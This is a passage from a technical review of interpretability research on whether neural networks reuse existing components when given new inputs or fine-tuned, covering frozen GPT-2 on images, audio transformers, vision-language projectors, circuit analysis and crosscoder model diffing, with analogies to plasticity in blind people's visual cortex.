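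On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the text-trained network classified 68.2 per cent of the images correctly. With other frozen weights in place of the text-trained ones, the score was 61.7 per cent for random weights, 62.6 per cent for weights trained to memorise strings of bits, and 72.5 per cent for weights trained on images. Random weights with the same average and spread in each layer as GPT-2's scored only 56.5 per cent, so the scale of the trained weights does not explain their advantage.

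Lu and colleagues also reported that the frozen network did about as well as transformers trained in full on each new task. This more surprising claim did not hold up. For nearly every task, they had used the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At that rate, training the whole network was close to failing. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 and used separate validation examples to choose the best rate for each version. The table gives the percentage correct.

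| Version of GPT-2 | Nested list operations | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, one pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, frozen | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Text-trained weights, frozen | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random start, all weights trained | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Text-trained start, all weights trained | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Training all the weights worked better than freezing them on every task. Text training still helped the frozen network, but on handwritten digits its advantage over random weights shrank from 6.3 points to 0.5. The first column also reflects a fix to the original code, which had cut off long expressions and dropped their closing brackets, making many of them impossible to solve.

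The frozen weights cannot learn a new operation, so they can only apply old ones to new data. This supports the same-computation account, but it is only weak evidence of how well the old operations suit images. Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, so the frozen text-trained network is 56.3 points above chance and the frozen random one is 51.8 points above it. Random weights therefore achieve about 92 per cent of the text-trained network's margin above chance. A large random network mixes its inputs in so many ways that a trained output layer can usually extract something useful from the results. Studies of blind people have no equivalent control, so a useful response to echoes in V1 would not by itself show that the computation V1 developed for light suits echoes well.

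The researchers also trained the position signals and the layer norms, which rescale each number in a vector before the next stage. The network scored 25 per cent on CIFAR-10 when they trained only the output layer, and 54 per cent when they trained the layer norms as well. Rescaling can strengthen some signals and nearly remove others, so part of the improvement is closer to amplification than to the transfer of an old computation. But training the layer norms adds only about 7 points if the input layer and position signals are already trainable.

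Later work also found that text-trained weights help with images. *Better Together* (2025) started an image classifier from the weights of BERT, another language model. This classifier outperformed one that started from random weights, whether or not the researchers froze the transferred layers. *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (2026) added an intermediate "bridge training" stage and found that some language-trained layers remained useful for vision when frozen. These results support starting from text-trained weights, but they don't identify which operations carry over.

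### Word-copying heads on other data

An attention head that copies words might also copy bits. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) looked for such heads in six frozen layers of Google's Gemma 4 31B. Bektursun scored each of the 192 heads on how strongly it attended to matching words in English sentences, then removed the heads one at a time while the network performed four tasks on patterns of bits. Five heads ranked first or second in importance on at least one task, and four of them were among the 38 heads that matched words most strongly. Five heads chosen at random would include at least four of those 38 about 0.6 per cent of the time.

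One of the four heads also mattered when the network controlled a simulated robot that moved cubes. Removing it cut the success rate from 63 to 10 per cent, while removing a comparison head that rarely matched words cut it to 47 per cent. Over five training runs, removing the first head caused a drop that was on average 1.8 times as large as the drop from removing the comparison head. However, three other heads in the same layer mattered more. Within that layer, removing a head generally did less harm the more strongly it matched words, so the overall pattern does not predict which individual head will be important.

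Bektursun then used activation patching to test whether the heads carry the same information in the new tasks. In one task, the network had to recall the item paired with a given cue. Replacing a head's activity with its activity from a run with different bits reduced accuracy from 94 to 56 per cent but did not shift the answers towards those of the other run. The head's output therefore affected accuracy but did not by itself determine the answer.

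Freezing the weights does not settle whether a head does the same thing with bits as with words. Its weights are the same for both, so in one sense its operation is the same. But "copies matching words" describes what those weights do with text, and they may do something with bits that this description does not cover. Bektursun therefore claims that the same heads are important in both settings, but leaves open whether they compute the same thing.

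It is also unclear how new the inputs were. Bektursun says Gemma 4's weights came from text alone, but a version of its predecessor, Gemma 3, was also trained on images. Robot readings would probably be unfamiliar to the model either way.

### Image weights in sound classifiers

A spectrogram is a picture of a sound, with time along one axis, frequency along the other and brightness showing energy. Researchers can therefore start a sound classifier from the weights of an image classifier, then train all the weights. Gong, Chung and Glass (2021) did this with their Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST). They averaged the input weights for the three colour channels, because a spectrogram has only one channel, and stretched the image network's position signals to fit the spectrogram's shape.

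The classifier had to name the sounds in ten-second YouTube clips. Its score is mean average precision, which is 1 if it ranks the correct labels above all the others.

| Training clips | Random start | Image-trained start |
|---|---|---|
| 22,000 | 0.148 | 0.347 |
| 2 million | 0.366 | 0.459 |

The gain was smaller with more training clips, as expected if image training partly made up for a shortage of sounds. When the researchers kept the other image weights but started the position signals from random values, training on the smaller set gave a score of 0.305. Knowledge of how positions in a picture relate therefore accounts for about a fifth of the gain.

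Comparing image weights with a random start controls for the network's design, but it cannot show whether the network reuses operations or the image weights are simply easier to train. Pepino, Riera and Ferrer (2021) significantly improved the same kind of classifier without image training by changing how it represents position (*Study of positional encoding approaches for Audio Spectrogram Transformers*). A better score with image weights is compatible with all three accounts, because every weight could change during training.

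Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether the old operations survive. Palanisamy, Singhania and Yao (2020) did this in *Rethinking CNN Models for Audio Classification*, using an older type of image network that slides small filters over a picture. One filter might respond to vertical edges and another to horizontal ones. In a spectrogram, the first would respond to the sudden start of a sound and the second to the edge of a steady band of frequencies.

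Starting with image-trained weights instead of random ones raised a network's accuracy from 72.5 to 91.2 per cent on a set of 2,000 recordings of everyday sounds. Too little training is unlikely to explain the randomly started network's lower accuracy, because the researchers trained it for 450 passes through the data and the image-trained network for only 70. In the image-trained network, activity in the early layers after training on sounds correlated highly with their activity before it, while later layers changed more.

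However, this does not show that individual filters kept their operations, because the measure compares whole layers. It looks for weighted combinations of activity in one layer that match combinations in the other. Suppose one filter originally detected vertical edges (V) and another detected horizontal edges (H). If training changed them to compute V + H and V − H, the layer would still contain the same information, so the correlation would be perfect even though neither filter would do what it did before.

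Freezing layers gives better evidence. Freezing the first two of the network's four blocks of layers lowered performance by only 2 to 3 percentage points, although their filters then performed exactly the same operations on sounds as on photographs. This supports the same-computation account for the early layers. Freezing the third block lowered performance by nearly 10 points, so some of its operations apparently had to change, either slightly or into new ones. Showing that the early image filters were especially suitable would also require freezing random filters in their place, since random weights did surprisingly well in GPT-2.

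Neither Gong and colleagues nor Palanisamy and colleagues tracked individual filters. A direct test would find the pattern that each filter responds to most strongly before and after training on sounds, then remove the filters for which that pattern stayed the same and measure how much worse the network performs. Without such a test, the claim that a particular filter changes from an edge detector for photographs into an edge detector for sound is a reasonable guess.

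### How language models take in images and speech

Many systems that answer questions about images combine two trained networks, an image encoder and a language model. The encoder turns each patch of the image into a vector, and a small network called the projector converts these vectors into a form that the language model can process alongside words. Researchers can connect the two networks by training only the projector.

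Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (*LatentLens*, 2026) built nine such systems from three language models and three image encoders, training only the projector. They compared the vector for each image patch with the vectors that the same language model produces at various layers for words in about three million captions. For example, they counted a patch showing a clock tower as interpretable if its vector was closest to the one for "clocks" in a caption about a tower. An AI judge made these decisions and agreed substantially with human raters.

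In nearly all the systems, between 60 and 85 per cent of the patches were interpretable at every layer, including the input. Unexpectedly, patches at the input most resembled text from the middle layers, often the 8th or 16th. The early layers of a language model turn isolated words into representations of what they mean in context, and the projector seems to produce something like these representations directly. The patch vectors then changed little as they passed through the model.

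This supports the same-computation account, but it also means the input is new only in a weaker sense. The encoder and projector have already converted the picture's information into much the same form as the middle layers would receive from a sentence. V1 would be in a similar position if auditory areas had already computed the echo positions it received. Krojer and colleagues did not test how these resemblances affect the model's answers, so the model may not use some of the interpretable information.

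Speech can enter a language model through an even simpler connection. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues, 2026) describes training a single linear layer, with rescaling before and after it, between a frozen speech encoder and a frozen language model. With Gemma 2, which was trained only on text, the system got 3.2 per cent of words wrong when transcribing clear recordings. The speech encoder's own decoder got 4.1 per cent wrong but, unlike the linear layer, it had not been trained on this collection of recordings. The encoder had already learned to extract words from sound, which made the language model's task much easier than working from raw audio.

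Even so, the vectors it received were unlike word vectors. The typical similarity between a speech vector and the nearest word vector was between 0.11 and 0.14, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. The typical similarity between a word vector and its nearest neighbour was between 0.55 and 0.63.

In a second experiment, Kielian and colleagues fitted linear maps between the word vectors of different language models, which worked well for text. They then used such maps, and others trained on text, to carry speech vectors from one model to another. Across 113 variations and 628,167 transcribed recordings, every recording had at least half its words wrong. A map trained on speech vectors got only 3.2 per cent of words wrong on the best pair of models. Speech evidently uses directions that a map fitted to words does not carry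 across correctly.

A frozen language model can therefore make good use of vectors that are far from any it receives when reading text. This is stronger evidence than the image results that the model applies the same computation to a new kind of input, but Kielian and colleagues measured only how far the speech vectors were from the word vectors at the input. Krojer and colleagues found that the vectors for image patches often don't match those word vectors either, but do match the vectors that text produces in the middle layers. The same might be true of speech vectors.

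Matching vectors to text can miss information that has no obvious name. Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vocabulary*, instead separated the activity for image patches into statistically independent directions. Some directions responded to a kind of object, such as a zebra, others to a part of the picture, such as the upper left, and a few to a colour. In Qwen3-VL, directions for position became much more common in the deeper layers, while in two other models they stayed fairly rare. The language layers carry information about a picture's layout, but this analysis cannot show whether they use it or only pass it along.

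*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) studied Qwen3-Omni, a model that accepts speech and other audio. It used the logit lens, which takes the vector at a given layer and finds which words the model would favour if that layer were its last. Information from the audio first appeared about a tenth of the way through the layers, and activation patching showed that the model's answer depended on it. Deleting layers one at a time indicated that the first few convert the sound and that many middle layers are involved in retrieving the answer.

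By contrast, *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) found that words for sounds became readable mainly in the last five layers of the models it tested. The models and tasks differ, but the use of the logit lens may also help explain the late result. In Krojer and colleagues' systems, the logit lens identified fewer than a quarter of image patches as interpretable in the early layers, while their own method identified a majority. The logit lens may detect information only once it takes a form that resembles the model's next word.

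The audio-visual study also found that the models did not always use the information they held about a sound. When the sound did not match the picture, 61 per cent of the sounds could be identified from the models' internal activity, but their written descriptions captured only 23 per cent.

### The same question in text and in an image

Researchers can also keep all the weights fixed and change only the form of a question. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, asked three vision-language models to count objects, do sums, place coloured objects in order, recall facts and judge the mood of a scene. Each question came in a text version and an image version. In the counting task, for example, the model counted the bananas in a list of words or in a picture.

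For each version, the researchers estimated how much every attention head and neuron affected the answer. They kept enough of the most important ones to form a circuit that reproduced more than 80 per cent of the model's performance with everything else neutralised. They then divided each circuit into three stages: processing the list or picture, processing the words of the question, and producing the answer.

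| Stage | Overlap between text and image circuits | Effect of swapping this stage |
|---|---|---|
| List or picture | Near zero | No better than a random set of components |
| Words of the question | 12% | Little loss |
| Answer | 38% | Little loss |

The average overlap was 18 per cent, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either, with an adjustment for chance. Two circuits of 100 components each that share 31 have an overlap of 31/169, or 18 per cent, even though almost a third of each circuit is shared. Differences in size also lower the figure. On average, the text circuits used 7 per cent of the available components and the image circuits 15 per cent, so even a text circuit entirely inside an image circuit would overlap with it by only 47 per cent before the adjustment.

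Nikankin and colleagues ran a text question through the text circuit but replaced one stage, such as the answer stage, with the components that mattered most for images. The circuit still worked, so the model has several sets of components that can do the same job. Low overlap alone is therefore poor evidence that two circuits work differently. Only the components that processed the picture and the list could not replace each other.

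For the question and answer stages, this supports the idea that the components perform the same computation on information from a new source. The picture stage does not reuse the components that process lists, but it is unclear whether the components it uses had to learn a new computation. Qwen2-VL began as a text-only model, so its picture components may have had an earlier function in processing text, and a comparison made after training cannot show whether they did. Gemma 3's language layers received images from the start of training, so pictures were never a new input for them. Their training is more like growing up with two senses than like adapting to the loss of one.

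The models did better on the text versions than on the image versions, and the researchers suspected that information from pictures took too long to reach a form that later stages could use. Image vectors came to resemble the matching text mostly in the deeper layers, after other parts of the model had already used them. The researchers therefore took the image vectors from a deep layer and put them into an earlier one. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32 per cent of the gap with text. The same change usually helped less with text, so the extra processing alone does not explain the improvement.

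This fits the idea that later components keep performing the same operation and work best when a new input arrives in a familiar form. The size of the gain is less certain, because Nikankin and colleagues tried many pairs of layers and reported the best. Their rules allow 195 pairs in a 28-layer model, and picking the best of so many exaggerates the gain unless the pair is chosen using different questions from those used to measure the gain.

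Nikankin and colleagues compared images and text at the same layer, which may explain why their finding seems to conflict with Krojer and colleagues' finding that image patches resembled text from the moment they entered the model. If a picture enters in a form similar to text at layer 8 or 16, it will differ from text at layer 1 and resemble text more at later layers, even if the picture's representation hardly changes.

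### Critical learning periods

All these networks received the new input after long training on something else. Other experiments degrade a network's input for part of its training, then restore it and test whether the network recovers. According to *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025), Achille and colleagues found that such a deficit does lasting harm during critical periods early in training. Kleinman and colleagues found that a network's ability to combine two sources depends heavily on receiving suitably correlated inputs from them at the start of training.

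Critical learning periods can occur without the biological changes that make an adult brain less adaptable. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found them in networks whose layers only multiply and add. The effect depended on the number of layers and the structure of the data, and the paper linked it to competition between sources of information.

A small example shows how competition can make an early deficit last. Suppose that a network estimates a quantity y from two inputs, a and b, which both equal y whenever they are present:

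estimate = p·a + q·b

The network is accurate when p + q = 1, however the total is divided. Let both weights start at 0.01. In a network with one layer, training changes p and q by equal amounts while both inputs are present. With two layers, each weight is the product of two smaller ones, p = p₁p₂ and q = q₁q₂. If the two factors start out equal, the rate of change is proportional to the weight itself:

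dp/dt = 2p(1 − p − q) and dq/dt = 2q(1 − p − q)

The weights then change by equal percentages, so the ratios between them stay the same. While b is missing, q does not change. The table gives the value of q after b returns and training finishes.

| When b is missing | Final q, one layer | Final q, two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| From the start, until p reaches 0.9 | 0.055 | 0.011 |
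| After normal training, until p reaches 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

In a two-layer network, b ends up with about 1 per cent of the total weight if it is absent early in training, and a third if it is absent later. The weights can still change when b returns, but a already provides nearly everything the network needs, so little error remains to drive further learning.

This is amplification, since training changes only the weights on inputs that already had some influence. If q₁ and q₂ both started at exactly zero, q would stay at zero however long training continued, whereas a single-layer network could still raise it. A deeper network may therefore recruit a weak existing input much more easily than an absent one.

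The closest human parallel is a child with one good eye and one clouded eye, because both eyes see the same scene. If a is sound and b is sight, then in someone blind from birth, most of the weight in visual cortex would go to sound, and sight restored later would help little. Someone who went blind as an adult would keep more of the weight on sight. The weak effect of occipital TMS on Braille reading in people who went blind after about age 14 fits this pattern, with touch in place of sound.

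The results of late cataract surgery and the stable V1 maps of people born without working cones fit less well with competition for weight. The two inputs in the example start out equal and can replace each other completely, whereas sound does not carry the same information as light. Early blindness may still strengthen the response to sound, but competition is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

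## Comparing components before and after fine-tuning

After fine-tuning, researchers can run the same text through both the original network and the fine-tuned one. An equivalent comparison was impossible in the ten-week echolocation study because the trainees' visual cortex could not be returned to its earlier state.

Fine-tuning can change nearly every part of a model slightly, so the weights alone are a poor guide and researchers have to look at what the components do. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares language models with versions trained to follow instructions. In Llama-3.1-8B, this training changed all 291 arrays of weights. Yet in all the models tested, the layers kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original versions, where 1 means that two sets of weights point in the same direction.

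### Measuring change and importance

An attention head divides its attention among the current and earlier tokens (the pieces of text), in shares that add up to 1. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, measured how far fine-tuning had moved these shares. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over a set of test texts:

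ΔA = (1/n) Σₖ (1/dₖ) Σᵢ KL(Pₖᵢ ‖ Qₖᵢ)

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σⱼ P(j) ln[P(j)/Q(j)]

ΔA is the change in one head, n is the number of texts and dₖ is the number of tokens in text k. For each position i in the text, P is the head's shares of attention before fine-tuning, Q is its shares afterwards, and j runs over the tokens the head can attend to. If a head split its attention evenly between two tokens before fine-tuning and splits it 0.9 to 0.1 afterwards, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. The divergence is zero if the shares have not changed.

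The attention pattern shows which positions a head reads from but not what it copies from them, so fine-tuning could change what a head does without changing its pattern. The pattern can also change because the head's input has changed, even if its operation f is the same. A head in layer 20 receives vectors from 19 earlier layers, and fine-tuning may have altered any of them.

Li and colleagues compared activations using a similarity score that equals 1 when a layer arranges a set of texts the same way before and after training. The largest changes were in roughly the last tenth of the layers, where the score was about 0.7 to 0.9.

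Neither measure shows whether a component matters to the task. For that, researchers trace the circuit. They treat the route from one component's output to a later component's input as an edge, and ask how much the answer depends on it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) points out that removing edges one at a time takes two runs of the model per edge, which is impractical for a large model. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them together:

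S(u→v) = | mean over x of ∇L(x) · Δa(x) |

S is the score of the edge from component u to component v, and x is a text from the task. Δa(x) is the change in v's input when u receives a corrupted copy of the text with the key information removed. L is the margin, the correct answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer. The gradient ∇L(x) lists how fast L changes with each number in v's input. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With Δa = (0.5, −0.2) and ∇L = (2, 1), the score is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, so corrupting this edge should change the margin by about 0.8.

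The estimate assumes the margin changes linearly, which is only roughly true. It also averages over the texts before taking the absolute value, so an edge that raises the margin by 1 on half the texts and lowers it by 1 on the other half scores zero.

### Change and importance in four models

Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to Llama-2-7B with 7 billion. The tasks were judging whether a review was positive, answering questions about a passage and translating English into French, with two datasets for each. They corrupted the texts by masking the sentiment words, the answer in the passage, or the whole English sentence, depending on the task. They then kept the 400 edges with the highest scores.

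These edges alone preserved at least 90 per cent of performance. Corrupting the signals through them lowered performance by 79 to 86 per cent, while corrupting those through 400 random edges lowered it by 44 to 67 per cent. The drop for random edges is surprisingly large, because if 400 edges are nearly enough for the task, 400 others should hardly matter. Corrupting signals may do harm that removing them does not, but the ranking still looks like a rough guide to which edges the task requires.

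The top 400 can also involve most of the model's attention heads, as they did for one question-answering dataset, where they involved 109 of the 144 in GPT-2 Small. Still, they reflect function to some extent. Li and colleagues identified 24 induction heads in this model, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. About 13 of them would be among the 80 heads important for film reviews by chance. The published overlap works out to only 2, so judging sentiment seems to make little use of induction heads.

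Few of the layers whose attention changed most were among those with the highest edge scores. Importance was concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were spread more evenly. A researcher who looks for the parts that fine-tuning altered most may therefore miss the most important ones.

This doesn't show that the important layers contributed little to the improvement. Li and colleagues measured importance in the fine-tuned model, so a layer that was already essential before fine-tuning and didn't change would score high on importance and low on change. Comparing the edge scores in the two versions would be a way to find what fine-tuning added. Attention patterns also leave out the neurons, which made up a large part of the important components.

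The size of the attention changes is also puzzling, because the activations remained fairly similar. The average divergence was about 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and at most about 1 in Llama-2-7B. For a head that had put all its attention on one token, a divergence of 7 means that the token now gets less than a thousandth of it. Perhaps much of the attention that moved had little effect, or a few tokens with new shares close to zero inflated the average. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models need to change less because they already have more reusable features, but these two models also come from different generations.

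They then tested how training a model on one task affects its performance on another. Across 24 pairs of unlike tasks, such as sentiment and translation, performance on the second task generally fell. They report that in all four models it fell further when the tasks shared more of their top 400 edges. Their table only partly supports this. If every change it lists for unlike tasks is a fall, the correlation between overlap and harm is about 0.55 for Qwen2-0.5B and 0.25 for Llama-3.2-1B, but −0.06 for GPT-2 Small and −0.28 for Llama-2-7B. With 24 pairs, only the correlation for Qwen2-0.5B is clearly more than chance.

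Better evidence comes from an intervention in two of the models, in which the researchers froze the components that both tasks used and trained the rest on the first task. In all nine combinations they tried, performance on the second task was 2 to 84 per cent higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, so changes to the shared components probably caused some of the harm. However, the comparison was with training every component. Freezing the same number of other components might also have helped, since that too preserves more of the old model.

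Sharing edges did not cause this damage when the tasks were similar. GPT-2 Small improved by 47 per cent on film reviews after training on Yelp reviews, even though the two datasets shared 45 per cent of their top edges.

### The same circuit after fine-tuning

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues studied a single skill much more closely in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). They told Llama-7B which object was in each of seven boxes, then asked what one of the boxes contained. They swapped activity along one path at a time and found 72 attention heads that could match the model's full performance with the other heads neutralised. Some of these heads locate the mention of the right box in the list, others pass on its position, and a third set uses that position to retrieve the object.

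The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model. Random sets of heads scored at most 1 per cent.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model correct | Same 72 heads correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (small added weights) | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (all weights) | 82% | 72% |

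To check what the heads did, the researchers replaced the heads' activity with activity from a prompt whose answer was at a different place in the list. When they did this to the position-carrying heads, the model tended to name the object at the new place, both before and after fine-tuning, so these heads evidently still carried position after fine-tuning.

The researchers also patched the output of Goat-7B's fetching heads into Llama-7B, which then did as well as Goat-7B. Llama-7B's later layers could use this output without fine-tuning, so the two models must encode the information in much the same way. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning improved an existing mechanism.

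When the researchers traced the circuits of the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found 175 heads, which roughly included the original 72. After fine-tuning, the additional heads did the same kinds of work as the others. It is less clear what they did before. They may have done the same work too weakly to be counted, since the researchers had dropped any head that contributed less than 1 per cent, or they may have done something else.

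*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found amplification in another task, choosing which of two people in a sentence receives something. Removing groups of heads from the original circuit changed performance much more after fine-tuning than before. When the researchers copied the fine-tuned heads' attention patterns into the original model, each head in its circuit performed its original function better, so some of the improvement came from changes in where the heads attended.

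### Wrappers and rewired connections

Llama-7B could already do the box task fairly well. Fine-tuning might change components more when the model has to learn something it can't do. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this in small transformers that were trained to count letters and had learned mainly to count a's. They then fine-tuned the models to count b's, on strings that often contained exactly one more b than a. On those strings, a model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

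Many models learned this shortcut. Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper because it changes an old capability's output but leaves the capability in place. In models fine-tuned with a small learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons improved counting of a's and worsened counting of b's. A simple classifier could also still recover the number of a's from the activations.

Models that wrote short stories showed the same persistence. After fine-tuning to avoid plot twists, one model put twists in 12 per cent of its stories. Training it to write twists again raised this to 56 per cent in 30 steps. A model whose original training included no twists also started at 12 per cent but reached only 31 per cent after 30 steps, so the first model had evidently kept most of what it needed to write them.

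The wrapper result depends partly on the experiment's design. The researchers built the shortcut into the fine-tuning data and used learning rates 10 to 100 times smaller than in the original training. Both choices favour small changes. When the original training included more examples of counting b, models often learned to count it properly, even though the shortcut was available in most of the fine-tuning data.

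In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose tasks that the models did badly before fine-tuning, including addition, number sequences and least common multiples. They fine-tuned three models of 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters, mostly with LoRA, which adds small trainable corrections to frozen weights. At ten points during training, they traced the circuit again and counted how many nodes (heads and other components) and edges (connections between nodes) had entered or left it. As a share of the original circuit, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers.

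Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires the connections between components. But edges would turn over faster than nodes even if the scores fluctuated at random. Suppose a node has ten edges in the circuit, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of dropping out. The node drops out only if all ten edges do, which would happen about six times in a million. A better baseline would be the turnover between circuits traced from two sets of questions in the same model.

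The starting circuit is also an odd baseline. It reproduced the base model's output well, but that output was mostly wrong, so the circuit was hardly one for arithmetic. Changes in its edges may reflect the model dropping a bad method as much as improving a good one.

Still, the edge changes seem useful. Giving more trainable capacity to the layers with the largest edge changes improved performance by an average of 2.46 per cent over ordinary LoRA. Because components share a residual stream, a new edge usually means that a component has started using a signal it could already read. This resembles amplification, or the same computation on a new input, and does not require any component to perform a new operation.

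### Changing only the gain

In *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*, Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much amplification can achieve. They multiplied each head's output by 1 + β and trained only the β values, which started at zero. A β of 1 doubles the head's contribution, and a β of −1 removes it. Llama-3.2-1B has 512 heads, so they trained 512 numbers and kept more than a billion weights fixed. Where a head attended and what it copied could change only if its input changed.

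They compared this on four models with LoRA and AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant that determines where to put its trainable weights. The six tasks were all text classification, such as recognising phishing links. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Labelled examples | Gains only | LoRA | AdaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.0% | 68.3% | 71.2% |
| 30 | 79.8% | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| 100 | 82.7% | 83.1% | 82.7% |

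Changing only the gains worked best when examples were scarce, partly because the less constrained methods overfitted. Its lead at 10 examples therefore reflects less overfitting as well as the effectiveness of amplification. From about 300 examples, the other methods did better, so the best performance required changing more than the gains, though possibly only through a small adjustment to each head.

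Classification is also a favourable case for the method, because the prompts contained labelled examples and the model only had to choose among a few words. Oikarinen and colleagues expect the method to work less well on tasks that need fine control over the output, particularly when no existing head suits the task.

Some of the strengthened heads were useful for every task. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing two of these lowered average accuracy on four tasks from 70.7 to 66.8 per cent, and doubling them raised it to 71.7 per cent. Another head was already specialised for phishing links, and training gave it a large gain only for that task. On those prompts it attended only to the word "Phishing" in the labelled examples, and on other tasks its attention had no clear pattern.

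Stronger heads also change the mix of signals that later components receive, so a model can behave in a new way while every component still performs its old operation.

### A shared dictionary for two models

So far, the components have mostly been heads and neurons. Model diffing compares directions in activation space instead. One common tool, the crosscoder, learns a single dictionary of features for both versions of a model. For a text x, it approximates the activations at a chosen layer as

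h_base(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x)·dⱼ_base + b_base and h_chat(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x)·dⱼ_chat + b_chat

Here h is a model's activation vector and fⱼ(x) is the strength of feature j. Both versions share this strength, which is zero for most texts. The vector dⱼ gives the feature's direction and size in each version, and b is a constant. If dⱼ_base shrinks to zero while dⱼ_chat stays large, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. Researchers had interpreted such features as concepts that fine-tuning introduced.

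Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many features that seemed exclusive to the chat model were artefacts. The usual training method penalises the length of each vector to keep the dictionary simple. Suppose a feature has a true length of 0.1 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, and that the penalty is 0.2 times the learned length, d. For the base model, the crosscoder minimises (0.1 − d)² + 0.2d, which gives d = 0. For the chat model, it minimises (1 − d)² + 0.2d, which gives d = 0.9. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it at a tenth of the strength.

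This repeats the mistake of treating the lack of a measured response in a sighted person's V1 as proof that no information about sound reaches it. A second artefact occurs when the base model represents the concept at full strength but the dictionary reconstructs it from other entries. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features, one labelled base-only and the other chat-only, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

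To detect both problems, they measured how well each supposedly new feature could explain activity in the base model. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only features failed this test. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and does not penalize length, and most of its chat-only features passed.

These features also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 that looked most specific to the chat model, added them to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Adding the more specific half closed 50 per cent of the gap to the chat model's output at the start of a response, and adding the other half closed 6 per cent. About 40 per cent of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Others responded to false statements or to requests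 that the model should refuse.

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that even the better crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations, which is the distinction that matters most for a claim about reassignment. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes even attributing features to fine-tuning as a challenge, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that apparent differences between models can come partly from how the dictionary was trained.

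Newer methods deal with parts of the problem. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the crosscoder to narrow fine-tuning. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) trains a separate dictionary for each stage as a language model learns to handle images, and keeps the entries aligned. Researchers can then see a feature rotate or become more specialised, changes that a single shared dictionary would average away.

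Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, modelled how fine-tuning changes a model's computation. They kept the base model's neurons and trained a small addition in each layer to reproduce what the fine-tuned neurons do differently. The base neurons and the addition receive the same input, so a change in the input cannot be mistaken for a change in what the neurons compute.

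They applied this to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and a version of it trained to reason at length. When they put the original neurons back into the reasoning model and left the rest unchanged, its most likely next token changed 28.5 per cent of the time. With the additions, the figure fell to between 9 and 14 per cent. Fine-tuning had therefore changed the neurons' operations enough to affect the model's predictions.

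Most of the changes had no obvious link to reasoning. An AI judge classed 48 per cent of the features in the additions as ordinary language, 37 per cent as technical content and 9 per cent as reasoning. About 2.5 per cent of the features made the model write words like "wait", and they relied largely on computation that the base model already performed. Removing these features more than halved the length of responses, with no loss of accuracy on three of four tests. But Hu and colleagues note that a feature may represent a new computation or just an old one whose output has been rescaled or slightly rotated.

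Researchers can also swap parts between the two versions of a model. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) did this with models that judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Fine-tuning on example dialogues had made the answers worse, although the activations still distinguished the two kinds of text. For the two models with saved versions from each stage of training, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of another and traced the change to weights in the early layers. Laubrock then swapped activations at particular places in the prompt. From the middle layers onwards, swapping activations on the question after the text transferred the change between versions, but swapping those on the text itself did not. The model seems to have kept its representation of the text but begun to use it differently, much as V3 drew differently on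 a stable V1 in people born without working cones.

### Components that took on new work

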